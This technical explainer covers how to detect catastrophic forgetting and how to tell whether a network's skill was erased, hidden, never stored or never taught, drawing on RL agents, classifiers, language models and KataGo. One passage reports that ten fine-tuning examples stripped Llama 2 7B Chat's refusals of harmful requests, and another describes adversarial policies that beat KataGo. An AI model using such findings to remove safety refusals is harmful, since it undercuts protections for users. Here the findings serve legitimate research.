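where the sum runs over all the actions. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three actions give the best one a probability of 94%. Scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give it only 40%. A developer can record the highest probability in many familiar situations, choose a threshold that 95% of them exceed, and raise an alarm whenever the policy falls below it. This produces false alarms when several actions are equally good. It also misses confident mistakes, such as jumping in the one room where the agent has to wait.

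Ensemble disagreement compares the outputs of several networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data. Training makes their outputs similar in the situations they train on, but the outputs can differ widely elsewhere. Three networks might estimate the value of a jump as 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 in a familiar room, and as 1, 5 and 9 in a new one. The average is 5 in both rooms, but the variance rises from about 0.007 to 10.7. The main drawback is having to train and run several networks.

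Random network distillation (RND) needs only two small networks besides the policy. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed it to reward game agents for exploring. It works as follows:

1. Create a target network with random weights, which never change. It turns each game screen into a list of numbers.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent sees.
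3. For any new screen, measure the squared difference between the two outputs. A large difference suggests that the predictor has seen few similar screens.

For example, the target might output (0.5, −1.0) for a familiar room and the predictor (0.4, −0.9), a squared error of 0.02. In a new room, the target might output (0.8, 0.3) and the predictor (0.1, −0.4), a squared error of 0.98.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained predictors mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of that digit had a lower error on new images of it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method helped their best agent find 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level in many runs. The error also jumped when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, even at events it had already experienced several times. A high error is thus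 a sign that a situation is rare, and the agent may still handle it well.

The target has no randomness, so the predictor can in principle learn it exactly. This is an advantage over methods that predict the next screen, where the error stays high whenever the game is unpredictable. However, the predictor might also learn to copy the target everywhere, including on screens it has never seen. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this with the digits, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the loss of the signal over time, as the predictor adapts, as a serious drawback.

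RND is closely related to an ensemble in which each member adds a trained function to a fixed random one, and training pushes the sum towards zero in familiar situations. The trained function learns to cancel the random one, which is the RND predictor's task with the sign reversed. Each number in the predictor's output acts as one member of the ensemble, and the average squared error estimates how much the members' outputs differ.

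### When a forgotten situation looks familiar

All three signals are designed for situations that are new to the policy. A forgotten situation is not new, and that can defeat them.

Suppose a developer trains an RND predictor alongside the game agent, freezes it when the original training ends, and then fine-tunes the agent on other rooms. The predictor was trained on many screens from the skull room, so its error there is low. Fine-tuning doesn't change the predictor or the target, so the error for a given screen stays the same even if the agent now walks into the skull. More generally, a frozen detector that receives only the agent's input can't detect any change in the policy.

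If the predictor keeps training with the agent, it can forget too. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (Lee and Kim, 2019) describes this problem in agents that learn to fly a simulated combat drone. The predictor trains mostly on recently visited states, so its error can rise again for older ones and make them look new. This hurts exploration because it sends the agent back to places it has already explored. The rise in error could also warn that the policy has forgotten those states, but only by coincidence, because the predictor and the policy are different networks with different losses, and either can forget the skull room without the other. Lee and Kim's remedy is to keep training the predictor on stored states, which lowers its error on them whether or not the policy can still handle them.

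Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, tested on image classifiers whether detectors can recognise what a network has forgotten. Each network learned several groups of categories in turn. After each stage, the researchers sorted test images into three sets:

- known: the network classifies the image correctly
- forgotten: the network was right just after learning that category and is wrong now
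- new: the category comes later in the sequence

The study compared four detectors. The first used the probability of the predicted category. The second, ODIN, used the same probability after slightly altering the image and rescaling the outputs. The third, the Mahalanobis detector, measured how far an image's internal features lay from the average features of each category. The fourth was a separate generative network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learned what the training data look like and kept training at each stage.

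The table gives the lowest error each detector could achieve in telling two sets apart, where 50% is chance. The network learned eight different tasks, from flowers to house numbers, by plain fine-tuning. The first figure in each cell comes from just after the second task and the second from the end of the sequence (or one stage earlier for forgotten and new images, since no new categories remain at the end):

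| Detector | Forgotten or known | Forgotten or new |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 19.2% → 36.6% | 17.5% → 35.3% |
| ODIN | 32.5% → 36.9% | 7.6% → 4.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.9% → 49.4% | 16.8% → 46.6% |
| VAE | 50.0% → 49.5% | 50.0% → 50.0% |

After the second task, the Mahalanobis detector could distinguish forgotten images from new ones fairly well but could not distinguish them from known ones at all, which is the blind spot described above. Its averages for old categories stayed fixed while the network's features changed, and by the end it could hardly make either distinction. The VAE failed because it had also forgotten the earlier tasks.

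Output probability did better because it comes from the network that forgot the images, but its error still almost doubled over the sequence. The comparison also favors output probability, because the network classifies every known image correctly and every forgotten image incorrectly. Networks tend to be less confident whenever they are wrong, so the result does not show that low confidence is specific to forgetting. Comparing forgotten images with ones that the network had never classified correctly would help show whether it is.

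In a second experiment, all the categories came from a single collection of everyday objects. Output probability barely separated forgotten images from new ones, with errors of 48% to 49% under plain fine-tuning. A low probability could still indicate a problem, but it couldn't show whether the network had forgotten the object or never learned it. *Adaptive Retention & Correction* (2024) uses this similarity between forgotten and new images by treating data from earlier tasks as unfamiliar to the updated network, so that ordinary novelty detection can identify them.

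Later work examines why confidence becomes less reliable. *TOOD* (2026) reports that as a classifier gains new categories, its scores for older categories shrink relative to those for current ones. A threshold that worked after the first task would raise more and more false alarms on that task, even where the classifier is still right. The paper treats this failure as separate from forgetting the task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) also notes that confidence scores tend to get worse when a network learns tasks in sequence without access to its old data. Its method adds a score based on the geometry of the network's features, which needs no old data.

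These experiments all concern classifiers. For game agents, robots and language models, the case against a detector that keeps training is based on reasoning about how such a detector works and on Lee and Kim's observation.

The reasoning also suggests that combining a frozen detector with a frozen copy of the old policy would give a better warning. If the detector gives a screen a low error, the old policy probably trained on something similar, so its response is worth comparing with the new policy's. Suppose the old policy jumps over the skull with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.1. The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is then about 1.8, and the developer knows that fine-tuning has changed the response to a familiar situation. Running both policies roughly doubles the computation, although the developer could run the old one on only a sample of situations.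 A large divergence does not show which policy is right, because fine-tuning is supposed to change some responses. To find out, the developer can save the situation, run both policies from it many times and compare their rewards.

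## Finding out whether a skill was erased, hidden, never stored or never taught

Comparing two checkpoints can show that a policy now fails where it used to succeed, but the right fix depends on the cause. A hidden skill may need only brief retraining, while a network with no room for the skill needs more parameters or fewer other skills to learn. Before looking for a cause, a developer should repeat the failing situation enough times to rule out chance, and check for malformed outputs like those that caused part of the 4B coding model's decline.

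Training records show whether the policy ever met the situation. If an agent never entered the skull room, its failure there needs no further explanation. Visits alone don't show that the skill was taught, because an agent that entered the room 10,000 times and died every time never saw a successful crossing to learn from.

### Earlier checkpoints

The developer can run every saved checkpoint from the same starting positions in the room. If any checkpoint crosses reliably, the network once had the skill, and later training erased or hid it. If none does, the network probably never stored the skill, although it could have learned and lost it between two saves.

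Testing earlier checkpoints can reveal many problems that a model solved during training but fails at the end. Li and colleagues describe a reward-training run in which the checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model between them solved 76.7% of the AIME competition problems, while the final model solved 30%.

As with the GPQA scores, luck may explain part of such a gap. The tester should therefore pick the best checkpoint using one set of attempts and confirm it with a new set, as Shen and colleagues did. A checkpoint that crosses the room in 45 of 50 new attempts had the skill.

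### Other prompts and formats

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that a language model first infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. The model may therefore fail at an old task because it is performing a different one. If so, a different prompt should bring the old skill back.

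Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, tested whether old skills were erased or hidden in models that had learned several tasks in sequence. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, one model answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a later task. For each old task, the researchers took 100 questions that a model could no longer answer correctly and had a program search for a string of meaningless tokens to add to each one. With these strings added, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

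This result probably overstates how much survived. For each question, the program searched for a separate string that would make the model produce the correct answer or the opening of a correct explanation. Questions about whether one sentence follows from another have only two or three possible answers, so a long enough search might find a string that works even on a model that never learned the task. Running the same search on such a model would show how often that happens. A single string that also worked on questions not used in the search would be much better evidence that the skill survived.

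Sun and colleagues also gave the models the first part of a correct explanation. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters recovered part of their old performance when given the first 20%, which contained nothing decisive about the answer. To recover fully on two tasks, the largest model needed 40% of the explanation and the smallest needed 80%, but hints that long may have partly solved the tasks for them.

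Success with a neutral prompt is good evidence that a skill is hidden, but failure is weak evidence that it is gone, because the tester may not have found the right prompt. The test is also of little use for a game agent that sees only the screen, since the tester can at most change how the agent enters the room.

### Classifiers on the hidden layers

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. The tester freezes the network, records a hidden layer's activity in many situations, and trains the probe to predict the right response from those recordings. If the probe succeeds in new situations where the policy fails, the hidden layer still separates the cases that need different responses, but the output layer no longer uses that information.

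Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a loss of accuracy in the network's outputs shallow forgetting and a loss of accuracy in the probe deep forgetting. They measured both in image classifiers that learned ten tasks in sequence with different amounts of replay. A small replay buffer prevented most deep forgetting, but some shallow forgetting remained until the network replayed nearly all its old data. They argue that this happens because many different boundaries separate a few stored examples perfectly, and most of them are wrong for the images outside the buffer.

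The main danger of a probe is that it can learn the skill itself. A broadly pre-trained network may separate cats from ships well enough for a probe to classify them, even if the network was never taught those labels. The tester therefore needs to train the same kind of probe on a checkpoint from before the policy learned the skill. If both probes score 80%, the result is not evidence that anything specific to the skill survived. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

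A probe cannot easily distinguish an erased skill from one the network never learned. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that in networks trained without replay, the average features of old categories soon no longer lay among those of current categories, and behaved like the features of categories the network had never seen.

Sometimes the outputs alone are enough evidence. After recall of the first set of biographies collapsed in the experiment by Palit and colleagues, the network gave the right answer for only 12% of the old facts. But for 86% of the old facts, it still ranked the right answer first among the pool of possible answers for that set. Each pool held roughly 60 to 110 answers, so guessing would have been right 1% or 2% of the time. Similarly, the robot arm of Wołczyk and colleagues still gave some correct actions high probability after its success rate had reached zero.

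Palit and colleagues also recovered hidden facts by editing the weights. They found that fine-tuning had moved the network's internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction, towards the new answers. In the pre-trained language model OLMo 2 1B, they removed the largest component of each weight matrix's change since the start of fine-tuning. This largely undid the collapse, and it restored most of the lost facts even in a run where further training never recovered them. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

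Such an edit could restore old skills just by undoing the new training, so the researchers compared edited and unedited models that were equally accurate on the new facts. Once the models had partly learned those facts, the edited ones recalled more of the old facts. The method requires the weights from before fine-tuning but no old examples.

### Relearning speed

If a policy relearns a skill much faster than a comparable network learns it for the first time, some of the skill probably survived. A common way to express this is as savings:

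savings = 1 − (steps the failing policy needs) / (steps the comparison network needs)

If the policy needs 200 steps and the comparison network needs 2,000, the savings are 90%. If both need about 2,000, the savings are near zero.

When the skill is recall of unrelated facts, the test doesn't require measuring how quickly the network relearns, because practice on some facts cannot teach the others. In the retraining experiment from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, accuracy on the first task was about 20% after training on the second. Retraining on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half to 96%. This recovered score was also stricter, because it required the whole answer to be right, while the ordinary score required only the first token to be right.

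A skill that follows a rule is harder to test this way, because practice on half of the cases can teach the other half. The same paper reports that Llama 2 7B Chat went from refusing all harmful requests in a test to refusing none after training on ten examples that changed its identity. Training on ten examples of refusals then raised its refusal rate to about 99%. This suggests that the ability to refuse had survived, but a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse everything from ten examples. Training Llama 2 7B from before its safety training on the same ten refusals would test this.

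The choice of comparison network matters just as much for robots. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested two pre-trained robot models that learned tasks in sequence from demonstrations. Without replay, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The paper reports that a few steps of fine-tuning can restore performance on those tasks, and concludes that the knowledge had survived. But a pre-trained model also learns new tasks faster than a network with random weights, so its relearning speed should be compared with that of a checkpoint from just before it first learned the task.

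Slow relearning may mean that training erased the skill, or that the network lost its ability to learn. To find out which, the tester can teach the failing policy an equally difficult skill that it never had, or use the test with random targets described earlier. Hetherington and Seidenberg's "threes" served a similar purpose in 1989. In all these tests, the retraining should supply the right actions, so that a lack of rewards cannot slow the learning.

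Retraining only part of the network can help locate the damage, although researchers disagree about where it usually is. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that fine-tuning only the output layers is enough to reverse the apparent loss, because the loss comes from the first few tokens of an answer. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* traces the problem to the layers nearest the input. Freezing those layers during training on the second task raised final accuracy on the first task from 11% to 44%, while replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

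### Retraining on all the data together

To test whether the network lacked capacity, the developer trains a new network of the same size on all the situations, shuffled together, and then trains a larger one the same way. A game agent should learn from a fixed set of recorded successes, because if it collected its own data, it could again stop visiting some rooms.

If the network of the original size learns the skull room along with everything else, it has enough capacity, and the order or selection of the training data caused the failure. If only the larger network succeeds, the smaller one probably lacks capacity, but this is not certain, because Huang and colleagues found that larger networks also forget less about rare situations between one example and the next. The developer should therefore train the smaller network for longer and with more examples from the skull room. If it then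 learns to cross the room only by getting worse elsewhere, it lacks capacity. If both sizes fail, there may be too few recorded examples, or the screen may not show the information the agent needs.

A version that takes less compute starts from the existing policy. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to small language models trained mostly on English, with a penalty for changing their predictions on English text. A model that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. With a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models failed to reach the target for Spanish within 100 passes through the data.

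Longer training can also reduce a network's ability to learn, which might produce the same result. A new network of the same size, trained on the mixture from the start, avoids this problem. Marek and colleagues' 6-million-parameter model also failed when trained this way, so limited capacity is the better explanation there.

### The tests side by side

The table shows the expected result of each test if a single cause is responsible. "Control" means a checkpoint from before the policy learned, or should have learned, the skill.

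| Test | Erased | Hidden | Never stored: no room | Never stored: could not learn | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Successes present | Successes present | Successes present | Successes present | No visits or no successes |
| Earlier checkpoints | One succeeds | One succeeds | None is reliable | None is reliable | None succeeds |
| Other prompts | Fail | Some succeed | Fail | Fail | Fail |
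| Probe | Like control | Better than control | Like control | Like control or worse | Like control |
| Brief retraining | About as fast as control | Much faster than control | Works only at the cost of other skills | Slower than a new network | About as fast as control |
| New network, same size, all data | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails until someone adds examples |
| New network, larger, all data | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails until someone adds examples |

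Real failures can have more than one cause. A network with little spare capacity may learn to cross the skull room early in training, then lose the skill as other skills take up that capacity, so success at an earlier checkpoint does not rule out limited capacity as a cause. A skill can also be partly hidden and partly erased, in which case retraining is somewhat faster than for the control.

In an invented example, an agent crosses the skull room in 4 of 100 attempts. Its records list 40,000 visits and 9,000 successful crossings, so it had the chance to learn. The developer tests 20 checkpoints and finds that the one from 50 million frames crosses in 88 of 100 attempts, and in 86 of another 100. The network therefore once stored the skill. The failing agent does about as badly when it enters from the other side, crossing in 6 of 100 attempts, but this does not rule out a hidden skill.

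The developer then trains probes to predict whether the agent should jump, on a set of frames where guessing scores 50%. The probes score 93% on the successful checkpoint, 81% on the final agent, and 79% on a control checkpoint from before the agent first entered the room. Because the control scores almost as high as the final agent, the 81% is little evidence that the skill survived.

Next, the developer has several networks imitate the successful checkpoint's actions in the room and counts the updates each needs to cross it in 80% of attempts. A network with random weights needs 6,000, the control 2,100, and the final agent 2,000. The final agent's savings are 67% relative to the random network but only 5% relative to the control. The agent also learns a new room with a rolling barrel in about 2,000 updates, so it can still learn.

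Finally, a new network of the same size, trained on recorded successes from every room, crosses the skull room in 87% of attempts and does well in the others. The original network therefore had enough capacity for the skill, and later training erased it. The developer should retrain the agent on the skull room and keep frames from that room in the replay data. If the final agent had needed only 200 updates to relearn the skill, the skill would probably have been hidden, and brief retraining would have been enough.

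### A policy that fails without forgetting

A strong policy can fail in a way that looks like forgetting even though there is no sign that it ever had the skill. One example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to exploit it. These opponents lost to human amateurs, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when it searched ten million positions before each move. The strongest opponent let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect.

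KataGo learns by playing against itself, so it mostly sees positions that two copies of the same player would reach. In December 2022, its developer began starting 0.08% of these games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrained KataGo never lost to the original opponent. After further training, however, that opponent won 92% of games with only a slight change of strategy.

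Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo against an opponent and training the opponent against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at a superhuman setting. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network, and it too lost to ring attacks.

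Neither paper shows forgetting. When allowed some search, the later versions of KataGo in the nine-round experiment usually still beat the earlier opponents, so they had kept what they learned about those attacks. The training data still included games from all previous rounds, which worked as replay. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the remaining cause, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may learn to judge groups of stones in a way that fails on rings. This would be a problem of missing experience, but the experiments do not rule out limited capacity.

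KataGo's training history is public, so a researcher could have earlier checkpoints play from a fixed set of ring positions. If none of them defends well, forgetting is not the explanation. The researcher could then train new networks of two sizes on ordinary games mixed with many kinds of ring, leaving some kinds out for testing. If the larger network can master the training rings without playing worse in ordinary games but the smaller one can't, the smaller one lacks capacity. If both master the training rings but fail on the others, and training on more kinds of ring reduces those failures, missing experience is the better explanation. The researcher would also need to train a new opponent against each network, because the retrained KataGo had already beaten the old one.
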